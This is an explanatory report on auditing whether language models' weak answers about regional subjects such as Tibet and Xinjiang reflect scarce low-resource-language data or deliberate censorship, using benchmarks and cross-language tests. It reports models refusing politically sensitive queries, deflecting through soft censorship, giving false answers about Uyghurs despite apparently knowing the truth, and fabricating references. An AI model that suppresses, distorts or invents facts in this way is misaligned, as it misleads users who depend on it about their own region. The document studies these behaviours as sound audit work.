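# Telling missing data from deliberate suppression when a regional subject is documented mainly in a low-resource language

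## Why is it hard to tell missing data from suppression on regional subjects?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are often weaker on regional subjects, those tied to one place or people, such as a minority region, a local election or an Indigenous history. Much of the writing on such a subject may be in a low-resource language, one with little digital text available for training AI models. Tibetan is one, although more than seven million people speak it. A poor answer may simply reflect this shortage of text. It may also reflect a decision by the developer, or by a government that regulates the developer, to keep the model from answering well.

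Suppose a chatbot describes a French presidential election fully and accurately. When asked about politics in Tibet, or in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in north-west China, it gives a vague paragraph with two wrong dates. Observers disagree about whether this is censorship or missing data.

There is evidence that some language models censor politically sensitive subjects. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, show a case in which Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused a query that is politically sensitive in China but answered one that is sensitive in France. Chinese law requires such restrictions. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), developers apply them during training and in filters around the finished model, and they affect subjects including Tibet and Xinjiang.

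There is also evidence for the missing-data explanation. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on minority knowledge in three languages of China, with tasks on local culture, specialised subjects such as traditional medicine, and the languages themselves. The average score was 39 out of 100 in Uyghur, 32 in Tibetan and 20 in Mongolian. In Tibetan, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 36, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 38 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 40, though nobody suspects OpenAI of suppressing information about Tibetan medicine. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 67. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks centre on culture and language rather than contested politics. The results show that a model can do badly on Tibet without censorship, but that isn't enough to establish missing data as the explanation.

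### From a written text to an answer

Four candidate causes could explain the chatbot's vague paragraph:

- **Data scarcity:** the training text on the subject was too thin, for whatever reason, for the model to have learned it well.
- **Weak command of the language:** the model misreads Tibetan or Uyghur, or writes it badly.
- **Deliberate suppression:** training, filtering or rules are meant to make the model withhold, distort or degrade its answers on the subject.
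- **Safety-training spillover:** the model refuses or evades a harmless question because of training aimed at other, harmful requests.

They act at different points on the route by which a fact reaches a user.

That route begins when somebody writes the fact down and puts it online, and a collector copies the page. The amount of text collected varies enormously between languages. The web corpus in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) holds about 442,000 documents in Uyghur, 503 million in Spanish and 1.25 billion in simplified Chinese, or some 2,800 Chinese documents for each Uyghur one. The texts in a language can also come mostly from one kind of source. Religious sites supply 99 per cent of the documents in Dyula, a West African language, and Wikipedia supplies 90 per cent of those in Santali, a language of India. A model could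 learn a fair amount of Dyula grammar from such a collection but almost nothing about a local election, so data scarcity can occur without weak command of the language. Of the Uyghur documents, 36 per cent come from sites under China's national domain, which raises the possibility of suppression of sources, where texts are censored or shut down before any AI developer collects them.

Next the developer filters the collection to remove duplicates, text in the wrong language and unwanted material. Careless filtering can further reduce the little text available in a low-resource language. Deliberate suppression can also start here. Yadav and colleagues list corpus filtering among the places where censorship may enter. The others are later fine-tuning, training on human preferences, restrictive instructions and separate guard systems that screen inputs or outputs.

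During pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, it picks up facts by repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments that planted fictional facts in the training text and followed them over time. Each exposure made the fact slightly more probable, and the gain decayed unless the fact came round again. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives this dependence on frequency a mathematical form, using questions about scholarly references:

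recall quality ≈ σ(a · log N + b · log f + c)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), f is how well the training text covers the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models the formula accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. At the bottom of the curve, the models produced what the paper calls "templated fabrication", references in the right format with invented content. The study did not test facts about politics, but if they behave in the same way, scarce training text alone would produce two confident wrong dates about Tibet, with no intent to mislead.

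After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model to answer questions and to decline dangerous ones. This stage adds few facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to retrieve what it learned in pretraining, and that teaching it new facts this way is slow and can increase fabrication. A developer therefore cannot easily make up for missing Tibetan text at this stage. It is easier to change how the model responds on a subject it has already learned, and deliberate suppression and safety-training spillover both arise mainly from such changes.

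The last step is recall, where a model can fail to produce a fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original text, and as known only if the model gives it however the question is phrased. A model may encode a fact from a Tibetan-language newspaper in this sense but fail to give it when asked in French. Weak command of the low-resource language affects both how the model learns from text and how it understands and answers questions in that language.

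An auditor sees only the model's reply, and different causes can produce similar replies. A flat refusal may come from suppression or from spillover. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, refused 63 per cent of Yadav and colleagues' politically sensitive prompts, against 39 per cent for Qwen 2.5. A vague or false reply may come from scarce data, poor command of the language, or what researchers call soft censorship, in which the model deflects instead of declining. Yadav and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, which makes measurement cleaner but leaves out soft censorship, the form of suppression that most resembles missing data.

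### Confounding and the empty cells

Confounding is the mixing of two possible causes that vary together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. On regional subjects the two are the subject itself and its source language, the language in which most of the texts about it are written. A rough map of the available text shows the difficulty:

| | Written in French | Written in Tibetan |
|---|---|---|
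| **French politics** | Abundant | Almost none |
| **Local politics in Tibet** | Almost none | A little |

The two observers are comparing the top left cell with the bottom right. Subject and language both differ between those cells, so either could cause the drop in quality. Asking both questions in French does not separate their effects, because the model still had to learn most of the facts about the Tibetan subject from texts in Tibetan.

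The usual statistical remedy for confounding is to compare similar cases within each group and then pool the results, which requires each group to include cases with and without the supposed cause. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) gives the example of an invented prenatal programme. Hospitals using the programme lose 2.3 newborns per 1,000 births and the others lose 2.6, so the programme seems to help. However, only specialist hospitals adopted it, and they have better results anyway. Their mortality is 2.3 with or without the programme, while ordinary hospitals, none of which use it, have a mortality of 2.9. Adjusting for hospital type in a regression gives an estimated effect of zero. A careless reader might apply this estimate to every hospital, though the data contain nothing about the programme's effect in ordinary ones.

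Epidemiologists call the missing condition positivity. Every group must contain both treated and untreated cases, so 0 < Pr(A = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every group l, where A is the treatment and L the confounder. If A is the subject and L the language, the regional case is worse than the hospital one. Almost none of the French text is about Tibetan county politics, and nearly all the Tibetan text on politics is about Tibet, so neither language allows a useful comparison between subjects. If the missing combinations are completely absent, the subject and language columns in a regression are identical, and the regression can't determine how much of the gap is due to each. If a few such texts exist, such as translated news reports, the whole estimate depends on them.

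Collecting more of the same kind of text does not help. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) makes the point that even exact knowledge of the relationship where data exist gives no information about where they do not, unless the analyst adds assumptions. A flexible enough model will still extrapolate an estimate where there are no data, so *Regression and Causality* (2020) suggests, for simple cases, tabulating treatment against confounder to look for gaps before fitting anything.

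An auditor of language models can create the missing combinations of region and language, whereas an epidemiologist cannot go back and introduce a programme in last year's hospitals. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, using everyday questions about seven countries and regions, such as the age at which children start preschool. They took questions that already existed in the local language and in English, and had GPT-4o translate questions about the United States into the other languages. For each local language paired with English, this gave them all four combinations of region and language.

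Translation lets an auditor ask the same questions in each language, but it adds nothing to the model's training texts. A model may still fail a question about a Tibetan county in perfect French because those texts didn't contain the fact in any language. Poorly translated questions can also make a real difference look smaller, as can harmless subjects that an auditor has wrongly listed as censored. In Labrecque's example, recording the wrong status for 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group similarly shrinks the apparent effect from 0.3 to 0.18 deaths per 1,000.

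### Facts that travel and facts that stay local

How sparse the records are depends on the kind of fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regional knowledge, distinguishes region-anchored facts from region-embedded ones. A region-anchored fact, such as Lhasa being the capital of the Tibet Autonomous Region, concerns one region but also appears in major English-language sources. A region-embedded fact, such as the local name of an instrument played in a few Tibetan villages, is recorded mainly in local-language or specialised sources.

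Region-anchored facts are documented in a language that most models read well. If a model with good English fails on such facts about Tibet but succeeds on equally well-documented facts about France, scarce data is a weak explanation. An auditor learns much less from failure on region-embedded facts, because scarce data could plausibly explain it. Sorting facts this way also introduces a confounder, since the events that foreign reference works record are often the same ones a censor cares about, while facts about village instruments are rarely sensitive. A fair comparison therefore needs politically sensitive and harmless facts of both kinds.

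### Three effects to estimate

With all four kinds of question in hand, an auditor can separate the effect of the subject, the effect of the query language (the language in which the model is asked) and the effect of the two together. Write Y(s, q) for the score on subject s in query language q, with F for French and T for Tibetan:

- **Subject:** Y(T, F) − Y(F, F), a change of subject with the language held at French.
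- **Language:** Y(F, T) − Y(F, F), a change of language with the subject held at French politics.
- **The two together:** [Y(T, T) − Y(T, F)] − [Y(F, T) − Y(F, F)], the amount by which switching to Tibetan changes the score on Tibetan politics more, or less, than it does on French politics.

These add up exactly to the gap that the two observers were arguing about, Y(T, T) − Y(F, F). Invented scores for two models show how little that gap reveals alone:

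| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| French politics, asked in French | 90 | 90 |
| French politics, asked in Tibetan | 60 | 85 |
| Tibetan politics, asked in French | 85 | 60 |
| Tibetan politics, asked in Tibetan | 55 | 55 |

Both models drop 35 points from the first row to the last. The language accounts for 30 of those points in Model A and 5 in Model B, and the subject accounts for the rest, with no joint effect in either model. An auditor who asked only the questions in the first and last rows could not tell the models apart.

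In real test scores, the joint effect of language and subject can be large. Ying and colleagues found that eight models averaged 8.8 points higher on questions about Chinese culture when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, but tended to do better in English on questions about American culture, so a single penalty for leaving English cannot describe the pattern. The subject also has a separate effect. Li and colleagues tested models only in minority languages and found that they scored 11 to 14 points lower on questions about minority knowledge than on questions translated from Chinese tests.

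Measuring the three effects does not establish their causes. Weak Tibetan cannot explain Model B's 30-point loss on Tibetan politics, because the model also fails in French, but scarce data, suppression and spillover all remain possible. A joint effect is equally ambiguous. The model may recall facts best in the language in which it learned them, or a filter may catch forbidden words in one language and miss them in another.

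### The cost of each mistake

Wrongly accusing a developer of censorship blames it for a data shortage that may affect every developer. It also leads people to ask for the lifting of a restriction that does not exist, when the model needs more training data, such as Tibetan newspapers. After a few such accusations prove false, well-founded ones are easier to dismiss.

The opposite mistake is to excuse censorship as poor data. A developer can easily use this excuse to hide censorship, because text is scarce on some of the subjects that governments restrict. The excuse fails in at least one case. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, report that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually give false answers about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that the models hold the knowledge and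 that training suppresses it. More Uyghur text would add knowledge without removing the suppression, so people who rely on the models to learn about their own region would still get the official version.

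## How much worse do answers get when text on a region is scarce?

Answers can get much worse without any suppression, and an auditor who suspects suppression first needs to know by how much. On exam questions, leading models of 2026 score about 15 points out of 100 lower on facts about a region that mainly local sources record than on widely documented ones. In a few African languages, they do no better than guessing. Experiments that add or remove training text indicate that the shortage of text causes much of the loss, but they cover only Basque and Persian text.

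All the tests described here use closed-book questions, which a model must answer from training alone, without documents or search.

### Well-documented facts and local ones

The broadest measurement comes from INCLUDE-2.0, the benchmark that separates region-anchored from region-embedded facts. Romanou and colleagues collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. They come from school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and sorted them into four types: region-anchored, region-embedded, region-agnostic and region-conditional. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere, while the answer to a region-conditional question, such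 as one about the speed limit, depends on the country.

The four commercial models, which the benchmark's creators call frontier models, scored as follows when they saw the questions in the original language:

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | Fall from anchored to embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 |
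| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 16.9 |

Scores fall by 14.5 points on average, and by about 21 with the English translations. All four models did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, so a regional subject does not seem to lower scores by itself. Scores fall when the question depends on a fact that English reference works rarely record.

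Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell by almost the same amount on average, 14.4 points, but this average is misleading because the drops varied widely. Google's Gemma 4 31B dropped 23 points, from 80 to 57. Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B dropped only 9, from 38 to 30, because it was already close to the guessing score and couldn't fall much further. An auditor who uses a weak model for comparison will therefore underestimate how much scarcity can lower scores.

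Averages over 91 languages also hide very low scores in some of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 94 on the Turkish questions but 23 on those in Oromo, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. No model scored above 27 in Oromo. These scores cover all four types of question, so weak command of Oromo probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Right in both languages, in one, or in neither

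Every question exists in both English and its original language, so comparing a model's two answers can suggest why it failed. If the model is right only in English, it may have trouble reading the original question. If it is right only in the original language, it may recall the fact more easily in the language it learned it in, or the translation may be faulty. If it is wrong in both, it probably lacks the fact.

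The table gives the outcomes, as rounded percentages, for all questions that depend on a region (conditional, anchored and embedded together). The last row shows what a model would get by guessing separately in each language.

| Model | Right in both | Original language only | English only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
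| Qwen 3 32B | 41 | 12 | 15 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Guessing | 6 | 19 | 19 | 56 |

Llama was right in exactly one language on 37 per cent of the questions, and guessing would produce 38 per cent. When a weak model answers correctly in only one language, that is therefore poor evidence that it knows the fact.

All four frontier models were more accurate in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while eighteen of the twenty open-weight models were more accurate in English, by up to 11 points. Romanou and colleagues tested each pairing of a frontier model with a language and found a statistically significant difference in 210 of 355 pairings, of which 208 favoured the original language. They leave the reason open, but the possibilities they mention include the mix of training text and the quality of the translations. An auditor who asks about a region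 only in English will tend to underestimate how accurately frontier models can answer.

Region-embedded questions show the largest shift of any question type from answers that are right in both the local language and English to answers that are wrong in both. Missing knowledge would produce this pattern, because a model that only had trouble reading the local language should still answer correctly in English.

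### Questions that almost no model can answer

Some facts seem to be missing from nearly all models. Romanou and colleagues call a question knowledge-dark if a group of 23 models collectively scores at or below chance on it in both languages. By this definition, 13.6 per cent of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions are knowledge-dark. The share is 34 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria, each with more than 5,000 questions, and 25 per cent for Ethiopia. Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceed 30 per cent, but on fewer than 260 questions each.

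The models come from developers in North America, Europe and China, so suppression by one developer could not make every model fail a question. It is hard to see why all the developers would want to hide the contents of Ghanaian school exams. Scarce text is a much more plausible explanation.

The label is still only approximate. Most of the 23 models are open-weight, so a frontier model may know some of the dark facts. A group of models that don't know a fact should score about 25, but the 23 models score significantly below that on roughly half of the dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria and on most of Qatar's. Something must be drawing them towards the same wrong option. It could be a common misconception, a mistranslation or an error in the answer key, none of which is quite the same as missing text.

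INCLUDE-2.0 is also limited as an audit tool because its questions are multiple-choice, so models can't give the vague or evasive paragraphs that usually make people suspect censorship. Not all of GPT-5.5's translations were checked either, and a garbled name for a local dance can cause a wrong answer in English that looks like a gap in the model's knowledge.

The labels are a further weakness. GPT-5.5 judged whether English-language reference works reliably document each fact, and two people repeated the task on 100 questions. The paper gives two figures for how often they agreed with the model, 76 and 80 per cent. The labelling also carries some risk of circularity, because a model may tend to judge a fact obscure when it does not know it. The exams also differ between countries, so Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank countries or languages. The 14.5-point fall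 therefore measures how scores vary with judged availability. Showing that scarce text causes the fall would require an experiment that changes the text available.

### Adding the missing text

In *BERTAQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues at the University of the Basque Country (2024) tested language models on 4,756 trivia questions, each with three options, written in Basque and professionally translated into English. About half are local, such as the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota. The rest are global, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. In English, GPT-4 Turbo scored 92 on the global questions and 72 on the local ones. The average gap across all the models was 27 points.

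The researchers searched the web for the answers to 50 local questions that the two best models had both got wrong. They found 24 of the answers easily. Others took several searches or a search in Basque, and they never found the rest.

They then compared Meta's Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of the same model whose developers had continued its pretraining on Basque text, mostly news. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison with the newer Llama 3.1, using 4.3 million Basque documents. All the scores below are for questions asked in English, where guessing gives 33:

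| Model | Local, before | Local, after Basque training | Global, before | Global, after Basque training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.0 | 74.7 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

This is strong evidence of scarcity because the developers added only training text, while the questions, the query language and the original model stayed the same. A general improvement would have raised the global scores as well, but for Llama 2 they fell. Better command of Basque cannot explain a gain on questions in English. Spillover from safety training cannot explain it either, because the Llama 2 models were base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to refuse. They also could not refuse in this test, because the researchers took whichever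 option the model rated most probable as its answer.

For comparison, Sainz and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on instructions and answers they had translated into Basque, without the Basque documents. This training data contained a lot of Basque but little about the Basque Country. The model's score on a Basque grammar test rose from 74 to 84, but its score on local questions fell from 49 to 47 in English and did not improve in Basque.

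Training in Basque can improve a model enough to change how models rank. On local questions asked in Basque, the 70B version of Llama 3.1 with Basque training scored 78 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75, although GPT-4o did better on global questions. An auditor who compared the two only on Basque culture could easily mistake GPT-4o's lower score for reluctance to answer.

Both studies come from the same research group and concern one language, for which millions of documents were available for further training. Many languages don't have that much text. The method's results are also harder to interpret if the developer has trained the model to withhold answers, because further training might weaken that restriction while adding knowledge.

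### Taking text away

A more recent experiment works in the opposite direction. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text. They also trained versions on Persian text from which they had removed sentences about 500 facts, such as where a person died. Each version then had to pick the right answer in Persian over four plausible alternatives.

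| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None (English training only) | 26.0 |
| Complete | 46.6 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 |

Removing every sentence about the subjects erased about two-thirds of what the model had gained from Persian training. Removing unrelated text made no difference, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller volume of text. Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer caused a partial loss, which suggests that the model also combines information from neighbouring sentences.

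In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that mentioned the subject but gave no facts about it. Accuracy fell further, to 28. A model may therefore have had no chance to learn about a subject even if the name appears often in its training text. This matters for regional subjects, because a place may be named often but mostly in weather tables or hotel listings.

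The experiment also shows why English text does little to fill the gap. Globally known subjects appeared a median of 196,000 times in the English training text, while subjects from the Persian-speaking world appeared a median of 284 times. When asked in English, the version of the model trained without Persian sentences about these subjects scored 61 on the globally known ones and 21 on those from the Persian-speaking world, about what guessing would give. The model has 572 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But the experiment is the most direct evidence that removing text about a subject is enough to remove a model's knowledge of it.

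### Counting documents

If scarcity explains poor answers, recall should rise with the number of documents that contain a fact. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions was strongly correlated with the number of training documents containing the relevant person, place or thing. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on this problem, describes web text as having a small amount of knowledge that appears very often and a much larger amount that hardly ever appears.

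*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 12 languages. The researchers used OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public, and counted the documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris. For 1,197 facts, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. In Russian, the model almost always answered correctly when a fact appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

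That correlation describes how recall rises on average, but a count is a weaker guide to any single fact. Liu and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. They were right for 84 per cent of the facts in Greek but only 60 per cent in Spanish. Many of their errors were rare facts that the model got right anyway, mostly because it had learned them in English. This transfer from English was limited and mainly involved names. It was also more common in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so Tibetan and Uyghur, which do not, would probably benefit less.

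*Predictable Confabulations* measures how well models recall scholarly references, using the number of publications on a topic as a stand-in for the amount of training text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Both topics are harmless and in English. By the study's fitted formula, a tenfold increase in text on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the size of the model. Reaching 0.90 on the rural topic through size alone would take roughly 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

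Lack of text led the models to fabricate references rather than refuse. Only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration. The instructions discouraged refusals by demanding a list of references with no commentary, but a model that declines outright still behaves differently from most models that lack data.

These results are correlations, and one of the study's authors co-founded the company whose software checked the references. Publication counts are also a rough substitute for the amount of training text. Counting web pages may overstate how much text on a regional subject a model was trained on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates that English makes up a larger share of open-weight models' training data than of the web. A subject with a modest number of pages in a local language may therefore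 have almost none in the training set.

### Minority and Indigenous histories

Little direct evidence exists on Indigenous and minority histories. No benchmark seems to be devoted to Indigenous history, so anyone auditing models on it has to infer from related cases.

HiST-LLM (2024) is the history test with the widest reach. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), it draws on 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, reports that models did better on earlier periods and on the Americas, and worse on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. The Americas had many Indigenous societies before European conquest, so Indigenous history does not always bring low scores. But the test is built on a scholarly databank, and a model could do well on what archaeologists have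 published in English about a people while knowing little of the history that the people themselves tell. The regional pattern fits scarcity, but confirming that explanation would require counts of the underlying texts.

National history exams provide a little more evidence. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Polish history, cites a 2025 test on which models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, even when it was French. French has plenty of text, so some of the shortfall on regional history may come from the dominance of English rather than an absolute lack of sources. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (2025), small models had notable gaps in Lithuanian history, while GPT-4o did best in every language tested.

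*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on the history of China's imperial examinations. On its stricter score, China's DeepSeek-R1 reached 27, compared with 11 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 3 for Llama 4 Scout. The paper attributes DeepSeek's lead to training on large amounts of Chinese text, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored close to 30, so a high score doesn't require a Chinese developer. Comparisons between Chinese and American models on a region of China are therefore hard to interpret. The Chinese model may have seen more text on the region but may also be more heavily censored, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

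For minority peoples, the best evidence concerns culture more than history. Li and colleagues found low scores in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian. INCLUDE-2.0 also has many questions in Guaraní, an Indigenous language, and these make up most of its material from Paraguay. About 17 per cent of the Paraguayan questions are knowledge-dark, somewhat above the overall rate.

Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built a test from Indigenous cultural sources in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, and had native speakers check it. Most models showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge even when asked in English. Asking in Igbo did not make this significantly worse, but mainly reduced the quality of the models' language. They also found that models could pass multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, so scores on tests such as INCLUDE-2.0 may overstate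 what models know. If so, the 14.5-point fall may understate how much scarce text harms the open-ended answers people actually ask for.

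## What does asking the same question in two languages show?

Asking the same question in two languages shows whether a model's answer depends on the language. If the model gives a correct and specific answer in one language, it has learned the fact, so missing data cannot fully explain a failure in the other. The comparison rarely identifies the cause of the failure by itself. Many models recall local facts better in the local language than their weak command of it would suggest, and translating the question into English can lose that advantage. A poor English answer about Tibet therefore does not prove suppression.

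### Running the comparison

For this cross-language control, a native speaker writes a question in the source language, and a second speaker translates it into a language that the model reads well, usually English. The auditor asks each version in a new conversation, with the same settings and with search turned off. Because answers vary between attempts, the auditor asks several times and marks each reply as correct, wrong or refused. The auditor then repeats the procedure with harmless questions to measure how much the change of language worsens the answers when nobody has a reason to hide anything.

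For open questions, which a model can seldom guess, the results suggest the following:

| Source language | English | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The model learned the fact but cannot recall it in English | A faulty translation, or a restriction that works only in English |
| Wrong | Correct | Weak command of the source language | A restriction that works only in the source language |
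| Wrong | Wrong | The model never learned the fact | Suppression in both languages |
| Refused | Correct | A restriction or safety training that responds to one language | Chance, if the auditor asked only a few times |

Asking the same question in two languages is least informative when both answers are wrong, because suppression that works equally well in every language looks just like a fact the model never learned.

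### Facts with an article in only one language

The Sarwadharma inscription, from eastern Java, has an article in the Indonesian Wikipedia but not in the other large editions. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025) uses it to introduce a Google benchmark of the same name. A model may correctly date the inscription to 1269 when asked in Indonesian, but fail to do so when asked in German or Chinese.

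The benchmark, *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), has 384 questions about facts of this kind. The researchers searched Wikipedia in 12 languages for articles that had at least 100 views in a year but no counterpart in the other 11 editions. Google's Gemini drafted a question and answer from each article, and native speakers corrected them. Each question was then machine-translated into the remaining 11 languages, and other people checked the translations.

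The researchers report two scores:

- **Overall success** = answers correct in both the source language and another language ÷ all answers
- **Transfer score** = answers correct in both ÷ answers correct in the source language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success rate of the first eight models, at 41.6 per cent. Its transfer score was 65, so when asked in another language it failed to give about a third of the facts it had given correctly in the source language. Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached a success rate of 52.6 per cent and a transfer score of 77.

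With hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered some of the lost facts. Its overall success rate was 34.5 per cent without help, 41.4 per cent when it was told which language the knowledge was in, and 47.4 per cent when it was also given the title of the Wikipedia article. The title does not usually contain the answer, so the model must already have held many of these facts. When the researchers supplied the article text in its original language, the score rose to 94.3 per cent, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts rather than reading the text.

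The method uses Wikipedia as a guide to a model's training data. A fact with no German Wikipedia article may still appear on other German websites, in which case a correct answer in German does not show transfer from another language. None of the 12 languages is as poorly documented as Tibetan or Uyghur.

### Newer scores and the role of chance

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran the benchmark on 20 configurations of newer models, asking each question ten times in each language. Five of them scored as follows:

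| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |

The adjusted score corrects a flaw in the transfer score. A model that answers every question correctly on half of its attempts, whatever the language, would get a transfer score of only 50, even though language makes no difference to it. This is because when it answered correctly in one language, it would also answer correctly in the other only half the time. To avoid this, Bajpai and colleagues plot each question's share of correct attempts in the other languages against its share in the source language, and fit a straight line through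 zero. The slope of the line is the adjusted score, and 100 means that no accuracy is lost in the other languages.

The correction makes recent progress look smaller. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66 to 78, but the adjusted score rose only from 82 to 85. Most of the apparent gain came from more reliable answers in the source language. Auditors also have reason to repeat questions, since one correct answer in Tibetan and one wrong answer in English could be chance.

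Two other results affect how to run an audit. When the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its adjusted score fell from 82 to 60, so an auditor could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between languages. Averaged over all the models, the adjusted score was 79 between languages that share a script and 62 between languages that do not, but script made almost no difference on tests of mathematics and reasoning. A model that reasons well in Tibetan may therefore still fail to recall in English what it learned in Tibetan.

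### Local questions translated both ways

For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about locally relevant topics from much-visited Wikipedia pages. Human translators then put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

The researchers define the "mother tongue effect" as the score on local questions in the local language minus the score on the same questions in English. It averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o, all models from 2024 or early 2025. Some weaker models scored higher in English, as did the models as a group on the Hindi questions. Even the best models gave correct answers in both languages to only 46 per cent of the questions they got right in at least one.

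Scoring can create a false difference between languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to do 24 points better in local languages than in English. It had scored under 5 on questions written in English because its replies did not fit the format the scoring program required. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left the model out of their language comparisons. An auditor who saw only the scores might have concluded that something was blocking the model's answers in English.

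INCLUDE-2.0 showed that newer models are still divided, with frontier models tending to do better in the original language and most open-weight models in English.

### Separating fluency from access to the fact

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mixed results to two opposing effects. Most models understand English best, which helps them with any question in English. But they may recall a local fact more easily in the language they learned it in, which helps them with questions in the local language. Comparing the scores shows only the net effect.

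To separate the effects, the researchers gave 79 models two types of multiple-choice questions, each in English and in one of 13 other languages. The culture-neutral questions, 2,058 per language, came from a general-knowledge test. The others were culture-specific and came mostly from local exams, ranging from 73 questions in Japanese to 1,000 in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers removed any that were badly translated or did not need local knowledge.

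The analysis uses three differences, where θ is a model's ability on one type of question in one language:

- **LocalGap** = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
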